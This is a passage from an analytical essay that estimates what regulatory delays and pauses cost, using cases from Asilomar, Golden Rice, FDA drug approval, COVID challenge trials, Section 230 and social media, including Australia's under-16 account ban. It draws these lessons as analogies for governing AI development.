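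In 1974, Berg and other leading biologists announced a voluntary moratorium in a letter to *Science* and *Nature*, as *A Controversy On Tape* recounts. The letter asked scientists to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or DNA from animal viruses. Other work with recombinant DNA could continue. The letter appeared in July, and the pause lasted until the Asilomar conference, held on 24–27 February 1975 according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025). About 140 academic researchers came, along with journalists and company scientists, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Participants agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated danger, and that a few should wait.

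The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976 that required more secure rooms and weakened strains of bacteria for riskier experiments. No outbreak followed, and further work suggested that the original fears were exaggerated. The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially from 1979 and exempted most experiments within a few years. Biologists lost about seven months to the pause and then worked for several years under strict but loosening rules. An estimate of the losses should specify whether it includes those years.

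Some patients, such as people with diabetes, lost little to the pause itself. Researchers first made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it in 1982. Even if the pause delayed both steps by seven months, people with diabetes spent those months on insulin from pigs and cattle, which kept them alive but caused allergic reactions in some.

The basic formula for the cost of delay gives a less reassuring result. At a discount rate of 3%, getting every benefit of recombinant DNA seven months late, forever, loses 1.7% of their total value, a large loss for a technique behind much of modern medicine. The loss was small only if biologists later caught up. They probably did, at least in part, because they could continue most related work during the pause. Later steps such as clinical trials and building factories also took years, and a delay to one step does not delay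 the final product if other steps are holding it up anyway.

Historians used Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025 to question the usual account of the conference. Luis Campos of Rice University, who helped organize the anniversary meeting, told Michigan Public (2025) that it had become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in many ways. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) argues that the local rules that followed around Boston, which now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world, made commercial work possible rather than hindering research. That is plausible, since a company can invest more confidently once its neighbors have agreed on what it may do. But Boston also had Harvard and MIT, so the industry might have grown there under almost any rules. Its success still shows that early local regulation need not drive an industry away.

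*Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) highlights the European Molecular Biology Organization's role in developing guidelines on both sides of the ocean. Without European cooperation, an American pause might simply have moved the experiments abroad.

According to a more critical essay carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, letting scientists govern themselves protected their autonomy in the short run but eventually made the public distrust them. If so, Asilomar contributed to the later resistance to modified crops. This is hard to test because opponents had other reasons too, such as not wanting large companies to control seeds.

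Imperiale and Casadevall pair Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month later. Individual scientists organized the conference, while governments negotiated the treaty. The Soviet Union went on to research biological weapons in secret. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) calls this the best example he can think of that governments will break a norm if they think they can hide it. The biologists' pause was much easier to keep, because no laboratory could win a war by breaking it and a scientist who did so would have had trouble publishing the results.

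This difference limits what Asilomar can show about AI. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organization RAND, suggests that the rules for genetic engineering might be a good model if dangerous AI is easy to obtain, but that the nuclear model may fit better if it requires large resources and equipment that inspectors can monitor. Training frontier models now takes enormous data centers, so by these criteria Asilomar is the weaker precedent for controlling their development.

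### Europe's freeze and the case for Golden Rice

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004. Several member governments blocked approvals, though no law required them to, until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing modified food. The freeze ended when the EU allowed a type of sweetcorn to be imported but not grown. A World Trade Organization panel later found that the EU had caused undue delay.

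Europeans had plenty of other food, so most of the direct loss probably fell on farmers and seed companies. A farmer's loss can be substantial. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports a survey of four Philippine provinces in which insect-resistant corn raised farm productivity by an average of 30%, although the seed cost about twice as much as ordinary hybrids. ISAAA promotes crop biotechnology, and the farmers who chose the new seed may already have been more productive.

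Golden Rice was meant to address a much more serious problem, a lack of vitamin A in children's diets, which blinds 250,000 to 500,000 of them each year. More than half of those children die within a year of going blind. Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. Scientists added two genes that restart its production in the grain and had a prototype in 1999.

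Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life by going ten years without Golden Rice. They took from an earlier study both the estimate that India lost 2.3 million healthy years annually to vitamin A deficiency and a pessimistic scenario for how much the rice would help. They assumed that farmers could have started planting it in 2002, that its use would have spread gradually, and that the benefits would have continued indefinitely. At a 3% discount rate, a 2002 launch would have saved about 5.6 million healthy years, compared with 4.1 million for a 2012 launch.

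The figure of 1.4 million years comes from applying the basic formula, in which a ten-year delay loses about a quarter of the present value, to a total of 5.6 million. The formula moves the whole stream of benefits ten years later, and farmers take up a new crop slowly, so much of the loss would come after 2012, when fewer farmers would be growing the rice than if it had arrived on time. The paper's wording wrongly suggests that the whole loss fell between 2002 and 2012. India could still avoid part of the later loss if the rice spread faster after a delayed launch than it would have after an early one.

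Wesseler and Zilberman estimated the loss at $707 million, valuing a year of healthy life at only $500. A higher value would raise the total in proportion. Promoting the rice and maintaining the varieties would have cost less than $20 million, so the case for launching it is strong even if the estimated benefits are several times too high.

### How much fear would justify waiting

Because the benefits were so much larger than the costs, Wesseler and Zilberman reasoned that a sensible government would have waited only if it feared some further, irreversible cost, such as environmental damage or political trouble. They then calculated how large that feared cost had to be to justify waiting.

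In their model, the government thinks there is a probability q that its fears are unfounded. It expects to learn the truth at a rate h per year, so the average wait is 1/h years. If N is the value of launching the rice when nothing goes wrong, and r is the discount rate, waiting is better once the feared cost exceeds:

N × (r + (1 − q)h)/(r + h)

They set q at one half and the average wait at ten years. The threshold is then 61% of N, or about $1.7 billion, which they also express as $199 million a year for a decade. The threshold rises to $11.6 billion in the optimistic scenario for the rice. They call this threshold the economic power of the opposition.

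That name is too strong, because the calculation derives the government's level of worry from its failure to act, and a government may also fail to act because nobody has given it a finished variety to approve. The values of q and h are also assumptions. The $1.7 billion is best read as the minimum size of India's fears if the rice was ready and India was weighing costs and benefits in this way.

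The model implies that waiting is more attractive when an answer seems close. If the average wait is ten years, each dollar of feared cost counts the same as $1.63 of ordinary cost, and if it is two years, the figure is $1.89. Opponents therefore gain most by raising a new concern just before a decision. If they do this repeatedly, a government can agree to a series of short waits, each reasonable on its own, that add up to a long delay nobody would have chosen at the start.

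### Whether the rice was ready

The most damaging objection to the estimate is that it starts too early. Critics including Glenn Stone and Tom Philpott pointed out that nobody had commercialized Golden Rice even by the mid-2010s, so it was wrong to assume that farmers could have planted it in 2002. If breeders still had technical problems to solve, regulation did not cause all of the wait.

Wesseler and Zilberman's *Golden Rice* (2016) replied that experienced rice breeders and genetic engineers had expected golden rice to be available in 2002. It also argued that regulation had caused some of the technical trouble. Regulators approve each "event", meaning one particular insertion of the new genes into a plant. Because approval is expensive, breeders choose one event and spend years crossing it into local varieties. Without that expense, they could have tested many events at once and inserted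 the genes directly into several varieties, so a bad choice of event would have delayed them much less.

This reply makes it harder to separate regulatory delay from technical delay, but it does not establish the 2002 date, because developers of new technologies are often too optimistic about when they will finish. Breeders also improved on the prototype after 1999 by developing lines richer in beta-carotene, and different forms of the rice contain between 1.6 and 35 micrograms per gram. An early launch would probably have used a weaker product, although the pessimistic scenario allows for a small effect.

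The estimate depends heavily on this date. If the rice would have been ready in 2007 under reasonable rules, the same method gives a loss of about 660,000 healthy years by 2012. If it would have been ready in 2010, the loss is about 250,000, and if breeders needed until 2012 anyway, regulation had caused no loss by then. Any of the dates before 2012 still implies a large loss for a crop with no demonstrated harm to anyone's health. But anyone who attributes all 1.4 million lost years to regulation is assuming that regulation caused the entire wait.

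Critics also argued that other remedies, such as vitamin supplements and better diets, made the rice unnecessary. Wesseler and Zilberman accept that it would be unnecessary where affordable alternatives work, and that deficiency has fallen in some places, including the Philippines. They chose India because deficiency was likely to last longer there. Their reply is convincing for India in the 2000s, since those remedies had existed for years without solving the problem, but less so as a reason to assume that the benefits would continue forever.

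### The Philippine court rulings

The Philippines came closest to growing Golden Rice on a large scale. Its Supreme Court had already stopped the testing, planting and import of genetically engineered products once, in December 2015, but reversed itself the next year, according to ISAAA's *USDA GAIN Releases Philippine Biotechnology Update* (2016).

PhilRice, the Philippine government's rice institute, applied in February 2017 to run field trials of Golden Rice and to have it approved as food. That April, Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, filed a joint protest, according to the Philippine Court of Appeals decision. Regulators granted a permit for commercial planting in 2021, making the Philippines the first country to approve the crop. These four years are a better measure of regulatory delay than the whole period since 1999, though part of those four years went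 to trials that a careful developer would have wanted anyway.

On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit. TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* quotes the court's reasoning that "conflicting scientific views and uncertainties" created potentially grave threats to people and the environment. The order also covered an eggplant engineered to resist insects and was to last until government agencies submitted proof of safety. In August the court modified its decision but upheld the halt. PhilRice then asked the Supreme Court to overturn it.

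The court treated scientific disagreement itself as a reason to stop. Under that standard, opponents can prolong a halt by continuing to disagree, whatever the evidence. Food safety regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had all assessed the rice favorably. The objections also went beyond food safety. Greenpeace argues that Filipinos should control their own seeds and that more varied diets would address malnutrition better, and further tests of the rice could not settle either point.

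The Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025 and the halt remained in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Government projects to support the two crops had also stopped, and the U.S. Department of Agriculture warned that the country could lose critical progress. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (June 2026) mentions Supreme Court rulings that exposed flaws in the approval rules, but does not date them or say whether they ended the halt.

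An older estimate that Wesseler and Zilberman cite puts the value of Golden Rice to the Philippines at $16 million to $88 million a year. At that rate, the 20 months from April 2024 to December 2025 cost $27 million to $147 million. The true figure is probably lower, because the rice was only starting to reach farmers and vitamin A deficiency had already declined.

The Philippines had not turned against biotechnology in general. Its farmers were growing genetically engineered corn on 741,000 hectares in early 2025, up from about 11,000 some two decades earlier. In April 2026 regulators approved another modified rice, with extra iron and zinc, and MASIPAG promptly called for its suspension. The Philippine record shows that a few groups and a sympathetic court can stop particular crops, but not that fear of one product inevitably shuts down a whole technology.

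### Medicines and the two errors

In the early 1960s the United States escaped most of the thalidomide disaster because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. Congress responded in 1962 with a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs are effective as well as safe. The new requirement did not address what had gone wrong abroad, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. The FDA had also kept it off the US market with the powers it already had.

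A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that does harm or by withholding one that would have helped. The victims of a bad approval are easy to identify, because doctors can often trace their injuries to the drug. But when a patient dies of a disease while a good drug for it is under review, the family may never hear of the drug, and nobody can be sure that it would have saved that patient.

Drug regulators, like nuclear regulators, risk more blame for approving something bad than for withholding something good. Korzekwa does not know whether anyone designed this asymmetry, but he suggests that politicians may gain more from assigning blame than from giving credit.

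A simple calculation shows how strict a regulator should be. Let p be the probability that a drug is good, G the gain to each patient if it is, and L the loss to each patient if it is bad. Approving it does more good than harm when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means when:

p > L/(L + G)

The table applies this rule to three hypothetical drugs. Gains and losses are in years of healthy life per patient. The last column shows the result if the regulator counts the harm from bad drugs in full but only a tenth of the benefit from good ones.

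| Condition | Gain if good | Loss if bad | Probability needed | Probability a blame-averse regulator needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal, with no treatment | 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 71% |
| Serious, with a fair treatment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 91% |
| Mild | 0.05 | 1 | 95% | 99.5% |

How confident a regulator should be before approving a drug depends greatly on the disease. A single standard for every drug would be too strict for dying patients and too lenient for people with mild complaints, so the FDA could be too cautious about a drug for a fatal cancer but not about a headache pill. Blame aversion does the most harm where patients have the most to gain. If a drug for the fatal disease has a 50% chance of being good, patients should get it, but the blame-averse regulator would withhold it.

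The rule assumes that the regulator must decide now, but in practice the regulator can demand another trial, which delays the drug and provides information. Suppose the drug for the fatal disease has a 60% chance of being good, and approving it immediately would give each patient an average of one extra year of life. A two-year trial that settled the question would leave patients with nothing in the meantime, but it would raise the average gain to 1.2 years afterwards, because doctors would never use a bad drug. If nobody would otherwise find out whether the drug was good, the trial is worthwhile only if no better treatment replaces the drug within 12 years of the decision to hold the trial. With an earlier replacement, patients would lose more years of life during the trial than later patients would gain from it.

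Fewer new drugs reached Americans each year after 1962, and critics count the missing drugs as harm done by the law. That count needs the same kind of correction as the count of missing reactors. Some of the missing drugs would not have worked, and the law was meant to keep those from patients. Chemists may also have already found the easier drugs, in which case approvals would have fallen even without the law.

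Comparing countries is more informative. The drug lag is the time between a drug's approval abroad and its approval at home. Researchers can estimate the benefit lost to delay by multiplying the lag by the number of patients who needed the drug and the benefit to each. A fair count would also include the harm a slower country avoided because thalidomide and other drugs hurt patients elsewhere first. Even then, the comparison would miss drugs that no company developed anywhere because testing was too expensive.

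Some delays produce no information. When an application waits because the agency has too few reviewers, the drug arrives later and nobody is safer. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use them to hire more reviewers, which shortened reviews without lowering the legal standard of proof. Faster review of this kind doesn't harm patients unless hurried reviewers miss problems they would otherwise have caught. But review is only a small part of the seven to eight years that Amodei complains about. Most of that time goes to trials in patients, and a responsible company would run some of them even if no law required it.

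### Vaccine trials that infect volunteers

In an ordinary late-stage vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see how many in each group catch the disease. A human challenge trial deliberately exposes volunteers to the disease, so it needs fewer people and can finish in about two months. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates what the world lost by not using this method early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

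The main estimate assumes that researchers could have been ready to start a challenge trial in July 2020, when the ordinary trials of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines began. Those trials took four months, and a challenge trial would have saved two months. In a bolder version, researchers skip the preparation and expose volunteers directly to infected people from March 2020, which would have saved six months. AI Impacts calls this version very speculative.

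AI Impacts used two methods to estimate how many lives an earlier vaccine would have saved. The first starts with the Institute for Progress's estimate of the pandemic's total cost to the United States, $10–22 trillion, including 1.1–1.4 million deaths. It spreads that total evenly over 25 months and assumes that an earlier vaccine would have removed two or six of those months. The second compares the 540,000 American deaths in the pandemic's first year with the 430,000 in its second, and attributes the fall of about 10,000 a month to vaccines. AI Impacts multiplies American deaths by six for a rough worldwide total.

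| Time saved | US cost avoided | US deaths avoided, even spread | US deaths avoided, year on year | Deaths avoided worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $0.8–1.8 trillion | 90,000–110,000 | 20,000 | 120,000–660,000 |
| 6 months | $2.4–5.3 trillion | 260,000–340,000 | 60,000 | 360,000–2.0 million |

The two methods give estimates that differ by a factor of about five, and AI Impacts considers both too low. The even spread doesn't account for vaccines becoming widely available just after the worst months, and the yearly comparison leaves out new variants and people's declining caution in the second year. But the even spread may also be too high, since it assumes an earlier vaccine would have ended the pandemic earlier, and Americans kept dying in large numbers after vaccines arrived.

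The starting date is again a problem. According to the same study, preparing a challenge trial usually takes at least 12 to 18 months and could take as little as eight. Researchers have to produce the virus to a medical standard, find a dose that causes only mild illness, and set up secure units to house the volunteers. If preparation had begun in January 2020 and taken eight months, a two-month trial could have started in September and ended in November, about when the ordinary trials produced their results, so it would have saved no time. The two-month saving requires either faster preparation than the study's minimum or work done before the pandemic began.

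Finishing the trial sooner would also have helped only if manufacturers could have delivered doses sooner. AI Impacts raises this doubt about the six-month version, but it applies to the two-month version as well.

AI Impacts attributes much of the resistance to institutional review boards, the committees that decide whether medical research is ethical. Congress created them in 1974 after a series of scandals, including experiments that gave hepatitis to mentally disabled children at the Willowbrook School. The boards have since approved dozens of challenge trials for diseases such as malaria, cholera and influenza, but they need not justify their decisions, and researchers cannot appeal. They also face the same lopsided blame as drug regulators, and volunteers' willingness to take part does little to change that. The campaign group 1DaySooner found 38,000 people in 166 countries who wanted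 to join COVID-19 challenge trials, but researchers did not run one until several vaccines had been approved.

It is less clear how hard the vaccine companies pushed for these trials. AI Impacts thinks that Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions of dollars more by launching two months earlier. Korzekwa, also writing for AI Impacts, doubts this, because demand was not changing quickly and a company might simply have sold the same doses sooner. If he is right, the companies had little financial reason to ask for faster trials, and the boards were not the only obstacle.

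Even with these doubts, the case shows that a delay's length is a poor guide to the harm it does. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that slow challenge trials lost $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives for COVID-19 alone, and that countries that rejected nuclear power lose, each year, $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives. By those estimates, delaying a vaccine by a few months lost at least as much money as a century without the reactors. The vaccine delay did so much harm because the disease was killing thousands of people a day and disrupting the whole economy, and the vaccine had no good substitute.

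The American government did save time without infecting volunteers. Under Operation Warp Speed, it ordered hundreds of millions of doses of promising vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, so manufacturers could expand production while the trials continued. AI Impacts thinks these early orders and the program's research funding probably brought widespread vaccination forward by months. The government risked money on vaccines that might fail, but the FDA and Pfizer still resisted political pressure to get a vaccine approved before the November election.

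## The internet and social media: the cost of acting late

Governments delayed reactors, crops and vaccines, but most democracies let the internet spread with few restrictions. People on different sides of the AI debate draw opposite lessons from that choice.

Opponents of regulation credit light rules for America's success. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported in 2025 that Senator Ted Cruz said America's decision to regulate the internet lightly, while Europe regulated it heavily, "was critical and benefited America massively". Supporters of early rules point to social media. In January 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell said Congress had failed to act as social media harmed children, and "we cannot make the same mistake" with AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social Media*.

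Both senators could be right. A law that spares companies from paying for the harm they do helps them grow and leaves other people to bear the harm. The Institute for Family Studies argues that Section 230's liability shield has kept families whose children were victims of online predators out of court.

### Did light rules make the American internet?

In 1995, a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy had tried to keep its message boards clean, so a service that removed nothing would have been safer. Congress reversed this in February 1996 with Section 230, which protects sites from liability for users' posts even if they remove some of them. In July 1997, the Clinton administration released its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, a policy statement that changed no law by itself. Lawfare quotes one of its principles,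 "The private sector should lead".

Section 230 could have helped by letting sites publish posts without checking each one. If a site received ten million posts a day and an employee needed ten seconds to check each one, the site would need about 3,500 full-time checkers, which no start-up could afford. Without the shield, it would have had to risk lawsuits or limit who could post.

The effect is hard to measure because Congress gave the shield to every American website at once, leaving no similar group without it for comparison. Indirect evidence suggests that Cruz gives the rules too much credit. Yahoo, Amazon and eBay had all started by the end of 1995, before either rule existed. American firms also led the world in processors, operating systems and business software, where Section 230 hardly matters because those firms sell their own products.

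Europe also regulated the internet less strictly than Cruz implies. It adopted a strict privacy law in 1995, but since 2000 EU law has protected hosting companies from liability too, provided they remove illegal material once they know about it. Tech Policy Press reports that the EU's highest court narrowed this protection only recently. Google and Facebook won most European users while subject to European law, so those rules did not prevent a company from succeeding there. The rules may still have hurt European start-ups more, since they had to comply while they were small.

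China holds platforms responsible for what their users post, yet it produced Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. This shows that a country can build a large internet industry without light rules. But China also blocked many of these companies' foreign rivals, so we can't conclude from their success that strict rules are harmless.

American copyright law offers a closer comparison, because Section 230 does not cover copyright. Under a 1998 law, a site that hosts pirated material is generally protected from liability only if it removes the material after the owner complains. YouTube opened in 2005 and became the world's largest video site under this stricter rule. It probably needed some protection, since it could not have checked every video for piracy, but it did not need complete immunity.

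The United States had other advantages: a huge market with one main language, the world's largest pool of venture capital, leading research universities and a computer industry that defense contracts had helped build. Section 230 probably mattered a good deal to companies that host other people's posts, but there is much less reason to think that it, or the Framework, explains American leadership in technology as a whole.

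Even if the rules did everything Cruz claims, they would provide little evidence about slowing AI. They determined who would pay for harm after a website opened, and nobody proposed limiting when websites could open or how fast they could improve. The 1990s therefore provide no estimate of what a pause or a speed limit would have cost. Vermeer suggests internet-style governance only for AI that poses minimal risks.

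### How much harm social media did

The best evidence on early social media comes from Facebook's rollout. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other colleges in stages before opening to the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combines the dates it reached 775 American colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey from 2000 to 2008.

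They then compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges whose access stayed the same. This removes the effects of lasting differences between colleges and of anything that affected all students at once, such as a recession. It still requires that mental health was following similar trends in both groups beforehand. That was a concern because selective colleges got Facebook first and their students already had worse mental health, but the result held up in a range of checks.

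Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. The researchers equate this with a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. That increase would be about 200,000 of the country's nine or ten million full-time undergraduates at the time. The effect was largest among students already most at risk of mental illness. It seemed to come from students comparing themselves unfavorably with others, since those who lived off campus or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority suffered more.

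In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. They recruited 2,743 American users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts. A lottery then determined which of those who asked for less than $102 were paid to leave. The people who left gained about an hour a day, and spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They were happier and less polarized, but knew less about the news.

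*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger version, run before the 2020 election with about 35,000 users. One group deactivated their accounts for six weeks and the other for only one, so the results measure the effect of five extra weeks away.

| What changed | Who took part | Effect on mental health or well-being |
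|---|---|---|
| Facebook arrived at a college, 2004–2005 | Students | 0.085 standard deviations worse |
| Four weeks off Facebook, 2018 | American users | 0.09 better |
| Five extra weeks off Facebook, 2020 | American adults | 0.060 better |
| Five extra weeks off Instagram, 2020 | American adults | 0.041 better, but possibly due to chance |

The effects are small and similar in size, although the methods differ. The 2020 paper compares its results with a different index of young people's emotional state, which fell by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. The Facebook effect is about a sixth of that, and it seemed to come mainly from people over 35. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, but they stress that this estimate requires strong assumptions.

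Some researchers doubt that social media explains much of the decline in teenagers' mental health. The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in 2024 that studies had found mostly small or mixed associations, and that teenagers who are already unhappy may use social media more. A 2022 review by Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues pooled 226 studies and found almost no overall link with well-being. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) also describes the evidence on adolescents as largely correlational and the associations as often weak.

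The experiments support the skeptics' doubts about the alarming correlations. In the 2018 experiment, the measured effect of leaving Facebook was far smaller than the usual correlational methods would have suggested. In the 2020 experiment, those methods erred in unpredictable directions. But these errors equally weaken reviews that pool correlations and find no effect.

The experiments studied college students and adults, but most of the new laws concern children under 16, who may be more vulnerable. Paying one person to leave a platform also cannot show what would happen if all of that person's friends left too.

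### What a delay would have taken from users

Social media has benefits as well as harms, because people like using it. The users in the 2018 experiment wanted an average of $180 to give up Facebook for four weeks. Across an estimated 172 million American users, that comes to $31 billion for four weeks, or about $400 billion a year. Users who had spent four weeks off Facebook then asked for up to 14% less, which suggests that habit had somewhat inflated the first figure.

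Measured by what each person would have to be paid to quit Facebook alone, keeping it from Americans for a year would have cost them far more than the country loses each year from the reactors it didn't build. That payment is the wrong figure for a delay that affects everyone, because someone who quits alone misses the parties that friends arrange on Facebook, whereas if nobody had Facebook, the friends would arrange parties some other way.

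Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with college students to measure whether TikTok and Instagram made them better off. By the standard measure, they did. When the researchers also counted the harm that a platform does to people who don't use it, the total effect was negative. Many active users would have preferred that the platform not exist.

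Suppose a student would have to be paid $50 to leave TikTok while classmates stayed, but would pay $20 for everyone to leave together. An economist using the first figure would count a world without TikTok as a $50 loss to the student, even though the student would consider it a $20 gain. The second figure is the relevant one for a nationwide delay.

College students may be unusual in this respect. A grandmother who sees her family mainly through Facebook might lose as much if everyone left the platform as if she alone did, and so might a small business that finds its customers there. Still, the findings make it uncertain whether delaying social media would have been a net loss at all, which was not in doubt for vaccines or Golden Rice. They do not establish that social media as a whole is worthless.

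### Australia's age limit

Australia offers the first national test of acting late. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalties, and children may still view content that doesn't require an account.

Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. But surveys of children showed only modest declines in account ownership and use. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before the law took effect until about three months afterwards. The share with at least one account on a restricted platform fell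 from 52.4% to 42.1%, while the share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

Australia has roughly two million children in this age group, so the fall in account holding represents about 200,000 children. The number of accounts removed, 4.7 million, is much larger because one child can have several accounts, including forgotten ones, and can replace accounts that are removed.

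Barnes and colleagues studied a separate group of 408 adolescents. They looked for a sudden difference in social media use at age 16, since those just under and just over that age should otherwise be much alike, and found no clear difference. But they had designed the study to detect a 45-point gap in daily use, and a law could do a lot of good with a much smaller effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. This is some reason to think the law had a modest effect that the main test was too small to detect.

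Children kept their accounts mostly because platforms made it easy. In the eSafety survey, 50.2% of those who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or over. Technical tricks, such as disguising their location, were less common.

Enforcement has since become stricter. Meta says it has removed 1.5 million accounts in the first year, half of them since July, and credits better AI detection, according to HeadTopics' *Meta removes 1.5 million accounts in first year*. Parliament has doubled the maximum fine to A$109 million, and the regulator is still investigating Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The law also faces a High Court challenge on the ground that it violates the right to political communication, according to CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*.

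The survey found no change in children's sleep, self-esteem, distress or well-being. This is almost no evidence about whether social media harms them, because so few children stopped using it. Account holding fell by about ten percentage points. If every child who lost an account improved by 0.085 standard deviations, the size of the effect at American colleges, average well-being would rise by less than 0.01 standard deviations, too little for a survey of 803 children to detect.

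Beliefs changed faster than behavior. The share of children who thought that most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer thought that those without it were missing out. If children stay on a platform partly because everyone else is there, this change in beliefs could make it easier to leave. But the share of parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

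### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described the general problem behind Australia's difficulties. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, companies and users have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this, and recommended making decisions that can be reversed or corrected, so that people keep some control even after the technology has spread.

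The early history of Facebook fits the first half of the dilemma well. Until September 2006, the company admitted only people with a verified email address from an approved institution. This check was stricter than most platforms' age checks over the next two decades, and Facebook had already built it. A legislature that wanted to keep children out could have required the company to keep verifying its users. Instead, Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or older with an email address, according to the Tribune-Review's *AI regulation learns from social media mistakes* (2026).

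The second half is only partly true of social media, where late control has been slow and expensive but not impossible. Australia's law started poorly, mainly because platforms did not check ages properly, but their checks improved within a year. In the United States, juries in New Mexico and California found against Meta in 2026, and the California jury also held YouTube liable, according to *Lawmakers Want to Change How Capitol Hill Approaches Tech Regulation* (Office of Rep. Jake Auchincloss, 2026). Plaintiffs have begun to get around Section 230 by suing over the platforms' design instead of the content of users' posts.

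Acting late caused only the harm that an earlier rule would have prevented, but advocates of early rules often count all the harm that social media did before governments acted. In its first three months, Australia's law reduced the number of children using restricted platforms by about 5%. If harm is proportional to the number of children who use the platforms, a law that worked no better in 2010 would have prevented roughly 5% of the harm to children of that age. An earlier law might have worked much better, because fewer children and their friends would already have been online, but no country tried one.

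### Would a delay in the 2000s have revealed the harm?

A complete halt to social media in 2004 would have produced almost no information about its effects, because there would have been no users to study. If people come to depend on a technology after five years of use and its harms take ten years to become visible, starting two years later delays both by two years, and people still learn about the harms five years after they come to depend on it.

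Facebook's gradual release was more useful than a halt would have been, because it let researchers compare colleges that had the site with colleges that did not. The company expanded slowly for its own reasons, including limited server capacity and a wish to seem exclusive, and nobody analyzed the results at the time. The survey data that Braghieri and colleagues used were complete by the spring of 2008, but their study appeared in 2022. For most of those 14 years, no one had matched the survey to the dates when Facebook opened at each college, and a longer delay before the public release would not have fixed that.

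A regulator could have ordered such an analysis in 2006, but with fewer surveys to draw on, the answer would have been less certain. It would also have applied to a product that was about to change. The 2020 experimenters point out that Facebook had no news feed when it spread through the colleges. A test of the 2005 version could not have measured the effects of later features, or of carrying the site around on a phone. Researchers would have needed a new test for each major change.

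It is also unclear whether legislators would have acted on an early warning. The Senate held a hearing on social media and mental health in late 2021, and the Facebook study appeared the following year. In May 2026, members of Congress were still introducing bills. An estimate in 2008 that Facebook had raised depression among students by two percentage points might have led to a law, but later, better evidence had not yet produced one.

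A delay would have been most informative if it had applied to only some colleges. By the end of 2005, the vast majority of American colleges had Facebook, so researchers lost their comparison group and could follow the effects for no more than two and a half years. Over that period, the harm seemed to grow with exposure. If the company had kept a few dozen randomly chosen colleges waiting until 2010, researchers could have seen whether the harm continued to grow or students learned to cope. But students at those colleges would have gone without Facebook while their friends elsewhere had it.

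## Whether delays end and lost progress is recovered

Facebook's staged release ended without outside intervention because the company wanted to reach every college it had kept waiting. A government's delay lasts until someone with authority ends it, and a wrong guess about when that will happen can outweigh every other error in an estimate. At a 3% discount rate, the basic formula puts the cost of a six-month pause at 1.5% of a technology's value. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the pause lasts 30 years instead, the expected cost rises to about 7.3%, nearly five times as much, whereas valuing the technology at twice its true worth would only double the estimate.

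Progress may also fail to recover after a delay ends. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission resumed licensing less than a year after the Three Mile Island accident, but reactor orders, which had dried up before the accident, did not return. The share of the benefits lost for good, f, depends largely on whether a delay ends and whether progress then recovers.

### Barnett's case that a pause could become indefinite

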